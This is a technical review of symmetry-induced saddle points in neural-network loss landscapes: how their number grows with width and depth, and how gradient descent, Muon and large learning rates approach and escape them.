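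Rotary encoding changes which weight settings the symmetry forces to be critical. Without it, if the query and key weights for any one of a head's k dimensions are all zero, their gradient is zero too. With rotary encoding, the symmetry guarantees this only when the weights for a whole plane are zero. The eigenvalue count does not carry over to attention in either case, because the loss is not a squared error in the products of query and key weights.

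*GaugeQuant* (2026) uses these symmetries to make a model's weights easier to store in fewer bits. It rotates the value–output dimensions, with one rotation for all the heads that share value weights. It leaves the query–key planes alone because their rotations have too few free parameters to help. It also covers the point just after a feed-forward layer's activation. A rotation and its inverse cancel there before the next matrix, but the activation prevents the weights from absorbing the rotation completely.

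*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) aligns two models before transferring skills between them. It applies one rotation to each group of query heads and the key head they share. In a model with rotary encoding, this preserves the function only if the rotation stays within the planes that the encoding rotates.

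## How the number of permutation saddles grows with width and depth

In matrix factorization, the number of saddle families depends on the data through the eigenvalues of M, but copying and reordering neurons multiplies the number of critical points by factors that depend only on layer widths. Brea and colleagues published a first count in 2019, and Şimşek and colleagues derived exact formulas in 2021. The best-known argument that neural networks have many saddles is older and does not use symmetry.

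### Random functions of many variables

Dauphin and colleagues took this argument from statistical physics. A critical point is a minimum only if the loss curves upward in every direction, which is less likely to happen by chance when there are more directions. Suppose the Hessian were a random symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries centered on zero. Its eigenvalues would all be positive half the time with one variable, about 15% of the time with two and about 2.5% with three. All-negative Hessians are equally common, so saddles would make up 0% of cases with one variable, about 71% with two and about 95% with three.

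The height of the critical point changes these odds. Alan Bray and David Dean found that, for random Gaussian functions of many variables, the Hessian eigenvalues at a critical point follow a semicircular distribution, shifted by an amount that depends on the function's value there. At values near the global minimum, the whole semicircle lies above zero. At higher values, more of it lies below zero, so the critical point has more downward directions. Local minima much higher than the global minimum therefore become exponentially rarer as the number of variables grows.

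Dauphin and colleagues tested whether this holds for neural networks, using small networks with one hidden layer and shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They searched for critical points with Newton's method, which moves toward saddles as readily as toward minima. The share of negative Hessian eigenvalues rose with the error, as in random functions. But the eigenvalues did not follow a semicircle distribution, and many were zero.

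A typical Gaussian random function has isolated critical points, where the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, whereas copying neurons produces whole lines of critical points. Copying also roughly reproduces the tendency of higher critical points to have more downward directions. Şimşek and colleagues note that saddles copied from much narrower networks usually have higher losses, and that random functions show a similar pattern. The experiment therefore fits both explanations.

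The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the loss landscape as connected wide valleys instead of separate basins. It attributes the valleys to rescaling and permutation symmetry, although permutation symmetry is discrete and cannot produce a valley on its own.

### The 2019 count

Brea and colleagues start from a global minimum at which all n neurons of a layer differ, so the neurons have n! equivalent orderings. They compare n! with the number of permutation points, where two neurons have merged and the network computes the same function as one with n − 1 neurons in that layer.

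Any of the n − 1 neurons at a given critical point of the narrower network can be duplicated. The resulting n neurons have n!/2 distinct orderings, because swapping the two identical neurons changes nothing. This gives (n − 1)n!/2 permutation points for the n! equivalent copies of a minimum, or (n − 1)/2 per minimum. With three neurons there are six permutation points and six minima, while with 100 neurons there are 49.5 times as many permutation points as minima.

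Two merges can happen in two ways. One neuron can appear three times, or two neurons can appear twice each, which gives a ratio of

(n − 2)/6 + (n − 2)(n − 3)/8.

For n = 100, this is 16.3 + 1,188.3, or about 1,205. Pairs account for nearly all of it. For K merges, Brea and colleagues therefore count only the arrangements with K separate pairs, which gives the lower bound

(number of ways to choose K of n − K neurons) / 2ᴷ.

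For fixed K and large n, this grows like nᴷ/(2ᴷK!). The appendix of the 2019 paper gives a smaller constant, 1/(2ᴷeᴷK!), which is wrong. The table compares the formulas for n = 100.

| Merges K | Exact ratio | Lower bound from pairs | nᴷ/(2ᴷK!) | With the appendix constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 1,205 | 1,188 | 1,250 | 169 |
| 3 | 19,210 | 18,430 | 20,833 | 1,037 |

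The error is in the use of Stirling's approximation for factorials. One step replaces (n − K)ⁿ⁻ᴷ/(n − 2K)ⁿ⁻²ᴷ by nᴷ, but for large n this quotient approaches nᴷeᴷ. The missing eᴷ would cancel the eᴷ in the denominator. The conclusion that the ratio grows in proportion to nᴷ is still correct.

### Assigning m neurons to r distinct ones

Şimşek and colleagues count every arrangement of copied neurons, not only pairs. They start from a critical point of a network with r neurons, all distinct and in use, and widen the network to m neurons. Each of the m neurons is a copy of one of the r originals, and G(r, m) is the number of ways to assign the copies so that every original has at least one.

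There are rᵐ assignments in total. Subtracting those that miss an original, and correcting for the ones subtracted more than once, gives an alternating sum:

G(r, m) = rᵐ − r(r − 1)ᵐ + [r(r − 1)/2](r − 2)ᵐ − …

For three originals and four neurons, G(3, 4) = 81 − 48 + 3 = 36. Counting directly gives the same result, because any of the three originals can be the doubled one and each choice has 4!/2 = 12 orderings.

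Each assignment gives one critical subspace of dimension m − r. Two different assignments give at least one neuron different incoming weights, so their subspaces do not intersect. The 2019 ratio is G(n − K, n)/n!.

The alternating sum subtracts huge numbers from one another, and Şimşek and colleagues found their calculation unstable for minimal widths above 35. A recurrence with only positive terms avoids the problem:

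G(r, m) = r [G(r, m − 1) + G(r − 1, m − 1)].

The last neuron can be assigned to any of the r originals, and the other m − 1 neurons must cover either all r originals or all except that one.

### The sheets of global minima

The same construction applies to the smallest network that reaches zero loss, which has r* neurons, but the set of global minima also contains other sheets. At zero loss, a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero can have any incoming weights without creating a gradient. Several extra neurons can also share the same arbitrary incoming weights if their outgoing weights add up to zero.

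Let T(r*, m) be the number of sheets of global minima in a network of width m. If u of the m neurons contribute nothing, the other m − u must cover the r* originals, so

T(r*, m) = G(r*, m) + the sum over u from 1 to m − r* of C(m, u) · G(r*, m − u) · g(u).

C(m, u) is the number of ways to choose which neurons contribute nothing, and g(u) is the number of ways to divide those neurons into groups with shared incoming weights. The first values of g are 1, 2, 5 and 15.

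For r* = 3 and m = 4, one neuron is spare. The 36 arrangements with a doubled neuron still count. If the spare neuron is idle instead, it can take any of four positions and the other three neurons any of six orders, which adds 24 arrangements. This gives T(3, 4) = 60, as Şimşek and colleagues report.

### Mild and large excess width

If a task has minimal width r* = 30, a network of width m = 31 has one extra neuron. Each critical point of a 29-neuron network, which is one neuron short of the minimum, gives G(29, 31) sheets in the 31-neuron network. In units of 31!, this count is 29/6 ≈ 4.8 from arrangements with one tripled neuron plus 29 · 28/8 = 101.5 from those with two doubled neurons, for a total of 106.3. The count for the global minima is 16 in the same units, with 15 from arrangements with a doubled neuron and 1 from those with an idle neuron. Each 29-neuron critical point therefore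 gives 106.3/16 ≈ 6.6 times as many sheets as the global minima have.

For a network k neurons short of the minimum and a fixed excess width h, Şimşek and colleagues derive the approximation

G(r* − k, r* + h)/T(r*, r* + h) ≈ (r*)ᵏ / [2ᵏ(h + 1)(h + 2)…(h + k)],

which becomes exact as r* goes to infinity. With k = h = 1, it gives 30/4 = 7.5 instead of 6.6. For r* = 100, it gives 25 and the exact value is 24.1. With k = 2 and r* = 30, the approximation is 37.5 and the exact value is 29.6, so networks two neurons short contribute more sheets than networks one neuron short.

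For a given m, G(r, m) is largest when r is about 0.72m. Şimşek and colleagues found this numerically, and the exact limit of r/m as m grows is 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.721. At m = 31, the most numerous sheets therefore come from networks with only 22 or 23 distinct neurons. The table shows the effect of widening the network when r* = 30. The last column sums over all narrower networks, assuming that each width from 1 to 29 has one critical point up to reordering.

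| Width m | Ratio from 29-neuron networks | Ratio from all narrower networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.5 | 43,000 |
| 31 | 6.6 | 3,900 |
| 32 | 4.1 | 690 |
| 35 | 1.5 | 26 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 1.7 |
| 42 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

Non-global critical sheets outnumber the global minima until the width m reaches 42, which is 1.4 times the minimal width r*. For very large r*, the crossover is at about 1.47 r*.

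The reversal has two causes. First, each added neuron can copy any of 30 original neurons at a global minimum but only 29 at a critical point one level up. Once m is large, each added neuron therefore multiplies the ratio of critical sheets to global-minimum sheets by at most 29/30. Second, the global minima include arrangements with idle neurons, and the number of these arrangements grows faster than rᵐ for any fixed r.

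Şimşek and colleagues use the first effect to bound the total ratio by ((r* − 1)/r*)ᵐ for networks far above the minimal width. The bound does not hold at moderate widths such as m = 42, where it would be 0.24 but the ratio in the table is 0.88. At m = 60 the bound is 0.13, and the ratio is less than a tenth of that.

The bound also assumes a limit on how many critical points the narrower networks have. For networks one neuron short, the limit is one critical point up to reordering, which is hard to justify. The reversal does not depend on this assumption. The number of critical points of a 29-neuron network stays fixed as the wide network grows, so any finite number only delays the reversal. If the 29-neuron network had a thousand distinct critical points, their sheets would outnumber the global minima until m was about 70, instead of 37 with a single critical point.

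### Depth

In a network with several hidden layers, each layer has its own assignment of copies to originals, and any assignment in one layer can combine with any in another. Şimşek and colleagues therefore multiply the counts of both critical points and global minima over the hidden layers. Suppose the minimal network has 30 neurons in each of three hidden layers and the actual network has 31. For critical points that come from a network with 29 neurons per layer, the ratio of critical points to global minima is about 6.6 for each layer and about 294 for all three together.

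Adding depth increases the imbalance between critical sheets and sheets of global minima, whichever are more numerous. At width 60, the same calculation gives less than one critical sheet for every million sheets of global minima. Şimşek and colleagues describe a trade-off between width and depth, in which extra layers lower the product of the layers' ratios further once each layer is wide enough to bring its own ratio below 1.

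The figure of 294 covers only networks that are short in every layer, but a network can also have 29 distinct neurons in one layer and 30 in the others. If each such shape has one critical point, networks short in exactly one layer add 17.5 to the ratio and those short in exactly two add 124, for a total of 435. Brea and colleagues add the layers' contributions instead of multiplying them, because they merge neurons in one layer at a time. Their ratio for one merge in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons is 49.5 + 49.5 = 99.

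The global minima join into one connected set only if every hidden layer has at least one extra neuron. If the first hidden layer has an extra neuron but the second, with 30 neurons, has none, the minima form 30! separate pieces.

The product formula counts arrangements of copies, but in deep networks an arrangement need not correspond to a flat sheet, because the set of critical points can curve and have extra dimensions, as described in an earlier section.

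### Sheets are not volumes

Counting sheets counts a line the same as a high-dimensional sheet. For r* = 30 and m = 31, with 785 incoming weights and one outgoing weight per neuron, 15 of every 16 sheets of global minima are lines, which come from a doubled neuron. The other has 785 dimensions, because it comes from an idle neuron whose incoming weights are free. Both kinds have zero volume in the 24,366-dimensional weight space, as do the critical sheets. The ratio of 6.6 therefore does not mean that training is 6.6 times as likely to come near a critical sheet as to reach a global minimum.

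G also leaves out critical points with idle neurons, which Zhang and colleagues include in their classification. A point with an idle neuron is critical when that neuron's incoming weights satisfy a condition set by the errors. Points with one idle neuron add at most 14.5 to the 106.3 in the example above, and points with two add at most 0.5, so the ratio rises to at most 7.6. Idle neurons have a much larger effect on the dimension of the critical set. For odd activations such as tanh, Zhang and colleagues show that an idle neuron with 785 incoming weights adds 784 dimensions, whereas an extra copy adds one.

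*Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting* (2025) extends part of this to deep networks. It considers a network that is wider than a given one in every hidden layer, and the parameter settings where the extra neurons in its last hidden layer are idle and it computes the same function as the narrower network. If the narrower network is at a critical point with nonzero loss, then under mild conditions on the training inputs, some of these settings are critical points, including saddles, and others are not critical.

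### The assumptions behind the ratio

To count all the critical sheets, we multiply G for each narrower network by that network's number of distinct critical points, then add the results. Nobody knows the number of distinct critical points in general. In the small tanh problem of an earlier section, training came near one nonzero critical function from the one-neuron network and two from the two-neuron network. Ignoring sign flips, these functions give the three-neuron network at least 1 · 1 + 2 · 6 = 13 critical sheets. Listing the critical functions this way is not feasible for larger networks. Martinelli and colleagues note that the number of distinct minima can grow exponentially with width.

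T is based on the assumption that the smallest zero-loss network is unique up to reordering its neurons. This is reasonable when a teacher network labels plenty of data, but less plausible for a finite dataset with arbitrary labels. If the smallest network that fits the data has more weights than there are values to fit, its solutions typically form a continuous surface instead of a finite set of minima.

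Şimşek and colleagues prove that their sheets contain every global minimum only for inputs that cover the whole space and for activations without certain regularities. Softplus, the sigmoid and tanh fail the condition on activations, because neurons with opposite incoming weights can combine to give a linear function, a constant or zero, respectively. The sheets still exist for these activations, but there are additional sheets. For tanh, flipping the signs of an active neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged. Including the resulting copies raises the ratio in the 31-neuron example from 6.6 to about 6.9.

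The 2021 count excludes ReLU and linear networks, because rescaling adds weight settings that give the same function. In linear networks, continuous transformations of the hidden layer also connect many of the reordered copies, so the number of orderings is a poor guide to the number of separate saddle families.

The count also does not show that every point on a sheet is a saddle. When the network has one output, a sheet that copies a minimum can contain both strict saddles and local minima, as the section on duplicated neurons showed. Şimşek and colleagues did not determine whether all the critical points they count are strict saddles.

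*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the loss landscape changes while the widths stay the same, so a count based on widths alone cannot capture the change. The teacher and student each have two ReLU neurons without biases, the inputs are Gaussian, and the student's output weights always take their best values. If the teacher's two output weights have the same sign, the loss has no local minima other than the global one. If the signs are opposite, local minima appear at which both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron.

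The number of sheets alone does not explain why training can fail in a small network. Şimşek and colleagues trained students of width 5 on a teacher of width 4, and only some starting points led to a global minimum. Yet assuming one critical point per narrower width, the formulas give 150 + 30 + 1 = 181 critical sheets and T(4, 5) = 360 sheets of global minima, so the minima are already in the majority.

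### Newer counts of other things

Di Lillo (2025), in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, counts critical points of a random network's output, not of its training loss. In the limit of infinite width, as depth increases, their expected number converges to a constant, grows polynomially or grows exponentially. Which of these happens depends on the function that relates the similarity of two inputs to the correlation of their outputs, specifically on its slope when the inputs are nearly identical. These results describe how rugged the function computed by an untrained network is, so they do not bear on permutation saddles.

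*Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) counts saddles for a single neuron with N inputs. The inputs mix N independent hidden features, one along each axis, and the neuron's weight vector has length 1. Swapping weights or flipping their signs does not change the objective, so by symmetric criticality every direction whose nonzero weights all have the same magnitude is a critical point.

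Each weight can be positive, negative or zero, which gives 3ᴺ patterns. Brito identifies 2N of them as minima, where only one weight is nonzero, and 2ᴺ as maxima, where none is zero. Excluding the all-zero pattern as well leaves

3ᴺ − 2ᴺ − 2N − 1 saddles.

For N = 3 there are 12, and for N = 10 there are 58,004. The count grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even though there are no other neurons to exchange. The symmetry comes from the data, so correlated or unequal features would generally break it.

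Liu's method can show that symmetric critical points exist without locating them. It starts with a bounded region of weight space whose boundary contains no critical points. For each type of symmetry, it assigns an integer that summarizes the signed contributions of the critical points inside. If the integer is nonzero, the region contains a critical point with at least that much symmetry. Deforming the loss doesn't change the integers if the deformation preserves the symmetry and keeps critical points off the boundary, so one can compute them from a simpler loss. Liu works out examples for a softplus network, an equivariant network and a transformer. The theory requires a compact group, which excludes ReLU rescaling.

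Contributions from different critical points can cancel, so these integers do not give the total number of critical points. For example, the two-variable loss from the first section has minima at (1, 2) and (2, 1) and a saddle near (1.44, 1.44). In a large disk around the origin, the saddle contributes +1 to the type that is unchanged by swapping the weights and −1 to the type with no symmetry. The two minima together contribute +1 to the type with no symmetry. The totals are 1 and 0, so the index implies that there is a critical point on the line w₁ = w₂ but not that the two global minima exist.

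## How training approaches and leaves these saddles

How much critical sheets slow training depends on whether gradient descent comes near a saddle and how long it takes to leave. The number of sheets does not determine the slowdown.

### Why training almost never ends at a strict saddle

Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to any particular strict saddle if the step size η is below 1/K. K is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change, so no Hessian eigenvalue exceeds K in absolute value.

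Near a critical point with Hessian H, one step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement by I − ηH. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the factor is 1 − ηλ, so the displacement grows if λ is negative. By the stable manifold theorem, the points that never leave the neighborhood of a strict saddle lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, which therefore has zero volume. A start farther away converges to the saddle only if gradient descent eventually lands on this surface. When η is below 1/K, each step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so the starts that land on the surface after any given number of steps also have zero volume. The set of starts that land on it after any number of steps is a countable union of these sets, so it has zero volume too.

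This argument handles one saddle at a time, so it extends to any countable list of saddles. But the saddles from rescaling, rotation and neuron copying form lines, circles and sheets, which contain uncountably many points. The set of starting points that lead to each saddle has zero volume, but uncountably many such sets can together fill a whole region. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers: Non-isolated Critical Points and Invariant Regions* (2016) extends the theorem to these saddles by showing that countably many of the neighborhoods used in the argument cover an entire sheet. The paper also removes the requirement that one K apply to the whole weight space, as long as gradient descent stays inside a region where some K applies. Neural networks need this because the curvature of even ½(ab − 1)² grows without limit.

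*Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) proves a similar result for a method that updates one randomly chosen weight at a time. It assumes that the strict saddles are non-degenerate, which usually means that their Hessians have no zero eigenvalues. Saddles on a symmetry sheet do not meet this condition.

These theorems do not cover non-strict saddles, and they set no limit on how long the escape takes.

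### Passing several saddles in a row

For the function x² − y² and a step size of ¼, each step of gradient descent halves x and multiplies y by 1.5. Reaching y = 1 takes about 17 steps from y = 0.001 and about 34 from y = 0.000001. Escape time grows only logarithmically as the starting value of y shrinks, so a single strict saddle delays training only briefly unless its downward curvature is weak.

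Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) show in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that gradient descent can take far longer when it passes several saddles in a row. They construct a function of d variables with minima at (±c, …, ±c) and saddles at points such as (c, c, 0, …, 0). Gradient descent from a random point near the origin moves the coordinates away from zero one at a time, passing near d saddles. While one coordinate grows, the later ones shrink, which brings the point closer to the saddles ahead.

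At the rates from x² − y², if the first saddle takes 10 steps, the second coordinate halves 10 times in the meantime and then needs 17 steps to grow back. By then the third has halved 27 times and needs 46 steps, and the fourth needs 125. Each new saddle multiplies the total by about 2.7, so ten saddles take about 79,000 steps. A random displacement of size 0.001 at each saddle would reduce this to about 17 steps per saddle.

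Du, Lee and colleagues construct a function with a sequence of saddles and prove that plain gradient descent takes a number of steps exponential in the dimension d to minimize it. With occasional small random displacements, gradient descent takes only polynomially many. Gradient descent can therefore be slow even when every saddle is strict, but the theorem gives no reason to expect neural network losses to have saddles arranged this way.

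### Plateaus from nearly identical neurons

Physicists linked permutation symmetry to slow training in the 1990s. In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla analyzed "soft committee machines", two-layer networks that add up the outputs of their hidden neurons without trainable outgoing weights. A student network learned from a stream of fresh examples labeled by a teacher network. The student's neurons first became nearly identical, each equally similar to every teacher neuron, and the error plateaued. Small differences between the student neurons then grew until each one specialized in a single teacher neuron.

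*Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* attributes the plateaus to "repulsive symmetric fixed points". These are saddles in the fixed subspace where the neurons are identical, and training lingers near them until the differences between neurons grow. The paper derives an optimized learning rule that greatly shortens the plateaus by amplifying the fluctuations that break the symmetry. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* finds the same plateaus in simulations on a fixed training set with small learning rates.

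Gradient descent also takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's weight vectors are more alike, as Inoue, Park and Okada find in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*. A second-order calculation like the one for duplicated neurons explains why. If two teacher neurons have weights w + τ and w − τ, two identical student neurons can match them with an error of order |τ|². The downward curvature for pulling the students apart is proportional to this error, so for small τ the time to escape the plateau grows like 1/|τ|².

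Inoue and colleagues find no plateaus with natural gradient descent at low learning rates, no matter how similar the teacher's neurons are. Natural gradient descent takes larger steps in directions where changing the weights has little effect on the output. When two neurons are nearly identical, moving their weights apart is a step in one of these directions.

### Four ways a narrow network sits inside a wider one

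*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this picture to other architectures. It describes a layer as a sum of units, each of which computes φ(z; u) from its input z and multiplies the result by outgoing weights v. A unit can be a neuron with incoming weights u, a convolutional kernel, or an attention head with its key and query matrices as u and its value matrix as v.

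The embedding principle holds for these layers too. Zhang, Saxe and Latham list four ways to set the weights of one extra unit, each with changes to the other units' outgoing weights that keep the network's function the same.

| Extra unit | Condition on φ | Weights of the extra unit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | None | Same u as another unit, with a share of its v | Any neuron, kernel or head |
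| Zero | Some u makes φ zero for every input | That u, and v = 0 | Tanh neurons, linear attention heads |
| Proportional | φ(z; cu) = cφ(z; u) for c ≥ 0 | Multiples of another unit's u and v | ReLU neurons and kernels |
| Linearly dependent | φ is linear in u | Combinations of the other units' u and v | Linear neurons and kernels |

Fukumizu and Amari had already found the copied and zero cases for neurons. The proportional case combines copying with rescaling. An ordinary softmax attention head has no zero case, because with zero keys and queries it averages over all positions instead of outputting zero.

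Under gradient flow, identical neurons stay identical, zero units stay at zero, and units whose whole weight vectors are proportional or linearly dependent remain so. On each of the resulting invariant manifolds, a narrower network can compute the same function. Zhang, Saxe and Latham call the number of units this narrower network needs the effective width.

### From one saddle to the next

When the weights are at a saddle with effective width h, a small push that breaks exactly one of the constraints moves them onto an invariant manifold with effective width h + 1. Gradient flow then stays on that manifold and typically approaches a critical point there. If the network cannot fit the data with h + 1 units, that point is usually another saddle, and the process can repeat. The loss barely changes while the weights leave a saddle, then drops quickly as they move toward the next one.

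Ordinary training has no such carefully chosen push, so the cycle occurs only if the weights move away from a saddle mainly along one of these manifolds. Zhang, Saxe and Latham find two mechanisms that produce this, one driven by the data and the other by the initial weights.

In a linear network near the origin, the weights of every neuron grow along the singular vectors of the input–output correlation matrix, at rates equal to the corresponding singular values. For example, in a two-layer network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a target of diag(4, 1) and initial weights of about 0.001, the stronger direction grows like e⁴ᵗ and reaches 1 at t ≈ 1.7. By then the weaker direction, which grows like eᵗ, has reached only 0.0056. All the neurons now point in nearly the same direction, so the network is close to a manifold with effective width one. The loss falls from 8.5 to 0.5 and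 stays there until t ≈ 6.9, when the network learns the second direction.

The separation becomes sharper as the initial scale ε shrinks, because the weaker direction has only reached about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the stronger one reaches ordinary size. If the two singular values are equal, the network learns both directions at once and skips the intermediate saddle. Unlike the coordinates in Du, Lee and colleagues' function, the weaker direction keeps growing while the network learns the stronger one, so the waiting times do not compound.

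If φ is quadratic in u, as in linear attention, a unit's growth rate increases with its size. The simplest model is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0008, the larger reaches 1 at t = 999, when the smaller is still at 0.004. One unit therefore becomes active while the others stay close to zero, even if all the directions in the data are equally strong. If the second unit starts at 0.00099 instead, it reaches 0.09 by then, so closer starting values give shorter plateaus.

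These mechanisms predict different effects of width. Adding neurons to a linear network should change little, because the data determine the growth rates. Adding heads to linear attention should shorten the plateaus, because the largest of many random starting values tend to lie closer together. Simulations by Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirm both predictions. When they made the relevant singular values equal, only the first plateau remained in linear networks, while the later plateaus in linear attention became shorter but did not disappear.

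Linear networks that start with large weights of low rank plus a small perturbation are close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. In experiments, their loss first dropped rapidly, with no initial plateau, and then went through the usual sequence of plateaus and drops. Training can therefore visit saddles later without starting near one. Large random weights are almost never near a manifold with low effective width, and networks that start from them generally do not show this sequence.

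### Which saddles training visits

Zhang, Saxe and Latham trained six types of network that needed two units to fit the data, and each first paused at a saddle where one unit could compute the network's output. The linear networks paused where the units were linearly dependent, the ReLU networks where they were proportional, and the quadratic and linear attention networks where all units but one were near zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the saddles that training visits fall under the last three rows of the table, not the plain copied case.

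In the linear example, the neurons align because they grow in the same direction, but each keeps a length that depends on its random start. Two of them would become equal only if their starting values along that direction matched. Proportional ReLU neurons are still copies up to rescaling, so copying remains part of the explanation, but swapping two identical neurons is not.

This limits how well the previous section's counts describe training, because they leave out rescaling and idle neurons. For tanh, weight matrices with proportional rows do not form an invariant manifold. Tanh networks with small initial weights start out nearly linear, so their neurons align, but nothing then drives them to the saddle with effective width one. Zhang, Saxe and Latham expect that tanh networks do not generally move from saddle to saddle.

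In a ReLU network with one output and a finite dataset, copying a neuron at a local minimum produces another local minimum, even if the copy is rescaled, as an earlier section showed. Training can then leave this point only if some neurons are still close to zero or a training input lies on a neuron's kink.

The theory's claims about critical points and invariant manifolds hold for deep networks, but its analysis of training covers only two-layer networks. Only the early growth near zero has a proof, and the later steps rest on heuristic arguments and simulations. Zhang, Saxe and Latham also don't know whether their four constructions are exhaustive. If they were, then at every plateau the network would be computing something a narrower network could compute.

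### Deep linear networks

Jacot and colleagues described similar dynamics for deep linear networks in 2021. They proved that, as the scale of the initial weights goes to zero, gradient flow comes arbitrarily close to a saddle with rank-one weight matrices after escaping the origin along a rank-one path. They conjectured that it then visits saddles of rank two, three and so on until it fits the data.

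Two problems prevent a proof of the later steps. First, gradient flow might approach the rank-one saddle from an unusual direction that does not lead to the next saddle. Second, when the network has more than two weight layers, the loss at the rank-one saddle curves upward in some directions and is flat to second order in the escape directions, so the method used at the origin does not apply directly.

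Their experiments fit the conjecture. A network with four weight layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer, trained to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three, went through three plateaus. Other networks were trained on 20% of the entries of a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one. Those that started with small weights visited saddles, which slowed training but led them to nearly the right matrix. Those that started with large weights found matrices of almost full rank and predicted the missing entries no better than a network that always outputs zero.

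Jacot and colleagues also show how the initial scale determines whether training starts near a saddle. They set the variance of the initial weights to w^(−γ), where w is the width. The table gives their scaling laws for four weight layers at w = 1,000, leaving out the constant factors.

| γ | Distance to nearest global minimum | Distance to nearest saddle | Plateaus as width grows |
|---|---|---|---|
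| 0.75 | 0.07 | 2.4 | Disappear |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Stay about the same length |
| 2 | 1 | 0.03 | Become longer |

At γ = 2, the nearby saddle may be a point other than the origin, because setting only the first and last weight matrices to zero already gives a critical point. These two matrices have far fewer entries than the hidden ones. Their combined length is of the order given in the table, while the hidden matrices have a length of about 1.

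Jacot and colleagues find longer plateaus in wider networks when γ is above 1, whereas Zhang, Saxe and Latham find that width has almost no effect in linear networks. These results are compatible because Jacot and colleagues shrink the initial weights as the network widens, which moves the start closer to a saddle, while Zhang, Saxe and Latham draw the weights from a fixed distribution.

### Students of width 5 and width 45

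Şimşek and colleagues tested how width affects training when the minimal width is known. Their teacher network had two inputs and four sigmoid neurons, and it labeled 1,681 points on a square grid. They trained students with 5 and 45 hidden neurons, using 50 random starts for each width. To avoid mistaking slow progress for failure, they first used Adam on the full dataset, then a second-order method for up to 1,000 seconds. All the width-45 students reached a global minimum, but only some of the width-5 students did. In a test with three hidden layers, very wide students also succeeded consistently, while slightly wide ones typically failed.

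The counting formulas support the same conclusion. If there is one critical point per narrower width, as the previous section assumed, the ratio of critical sheets to sheets of global minima falls from about one half at width 5 to less than one in 400,000 at width 45.

But the experiment does not show that the counts explain the result. Şimşek and colleagues report that at least some of the failed students were stuck at local minima, and strict saddles cannot account for those runs. Width also affects how well the student's initial neurons cover the teacher's, as well as the number of sheets. With 45 random neurons, some are likely to start close to each of the teacher's four, but with five, a teacher neuron can easily be left without a match. A test of the counts would have to vary the number of critical sheets while keeping the starting coverage the same.

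Şimşek and colleagues looked for visits to saddles by training two-layer softplus networks on 10,000 MNIST images. In narrow networks, the gradient shrank and then grew again, as it would near a saddle, while the loss plateaued. Wider networks had shorter plateaus. In the widest, the gradient rose and fell repeatedly, which they interpret as many brief visits to saddles. A small gradient is only indirect evidence of a saddle, since it also occurs on gentle slopes with no critical point.

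### Muon

The sequence of saddles that training visits also depends on the optimizer. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update's nonzero singular values are all approximately 1. Near a saddle, the gradient has small components in the directions that lead away from it, and Muon enlarges those components.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyzes a simplified Muon without momentum. In a two-layer linear network, it learns all the singular directions at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker ones first. For the target diag(4, 1), the weights in both directions grow at rate 1, and their products reach the weaker target at t = 1 and the stronger one at t = 2. Gradient flow from weights of 0.001 learns the strong direction at about t = 1.9 and the weak one at about t = 6.9. In linear attention, under assumptions about how the initial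 weights align with the data, simplified Muon learns all the heads together, while gradient flow learns them one at a time.

Avoiding the saddles can lead to a solution that generalizes worse. In one experiment, a linear network had to translate from seven input formats to seven output formats but saw only 14 of the 49 pairs in training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, found a shared hidden representation of rank four that also worked for the unseen pairs. Simplified Muon fit the training pairs equally well but failed on the others. In a second experiment, small softmax transformers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The transformer trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but the one trained with Muon did poorly on those steps.

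Either optimizer can have the advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues added to each MNIST image a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned to rely more on the digit itself than Muon did, but when it was bright enough, Muon did better. All these tests used small models, so they don't establish whether or how much Muon's faster path would harm a large language model.

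### Large learning rates

Gradient flow cannot bring two different neurons together in finite time, but gradient descent with a large enough step size can. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) show that the threshold step size is 1/K, the same limit as in Lee and colleagues' theorem.

Let D be the distance between two neurons' weight vectors. Exchanging the neurons moves the weights by √2 · D. By symmetry, it also exchanges their gradients, so the overall gradient changes by √2 times the difference between the two. The gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved, so the two neurons' gradients differ by at most KD. After one step of size η, the new distance therefore lies between

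(1 − ηK)D and (1 + ηK)D.

Different neurons stay different if ηK is below 1. Above 1, they can merge because the lower limit no longer rules it out. The upper limit holds for every step size, so identical neurons never separate. It also limits how fast training can leave a saddle with nearly identical neurons. If two neurons are a millionth apart and ηK = 1, their distance can at most double at each step, so it takes at least 20 steps to reach 1. Escape usually takes much longer, because the downward curvature at a saddle is often far smaller than K.

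The result shows that two neurons cannot merge exactly below the threshold, but they can still come close. At ηK = 0.9, one step can reduce the distance between them to a tenth of its previous value.

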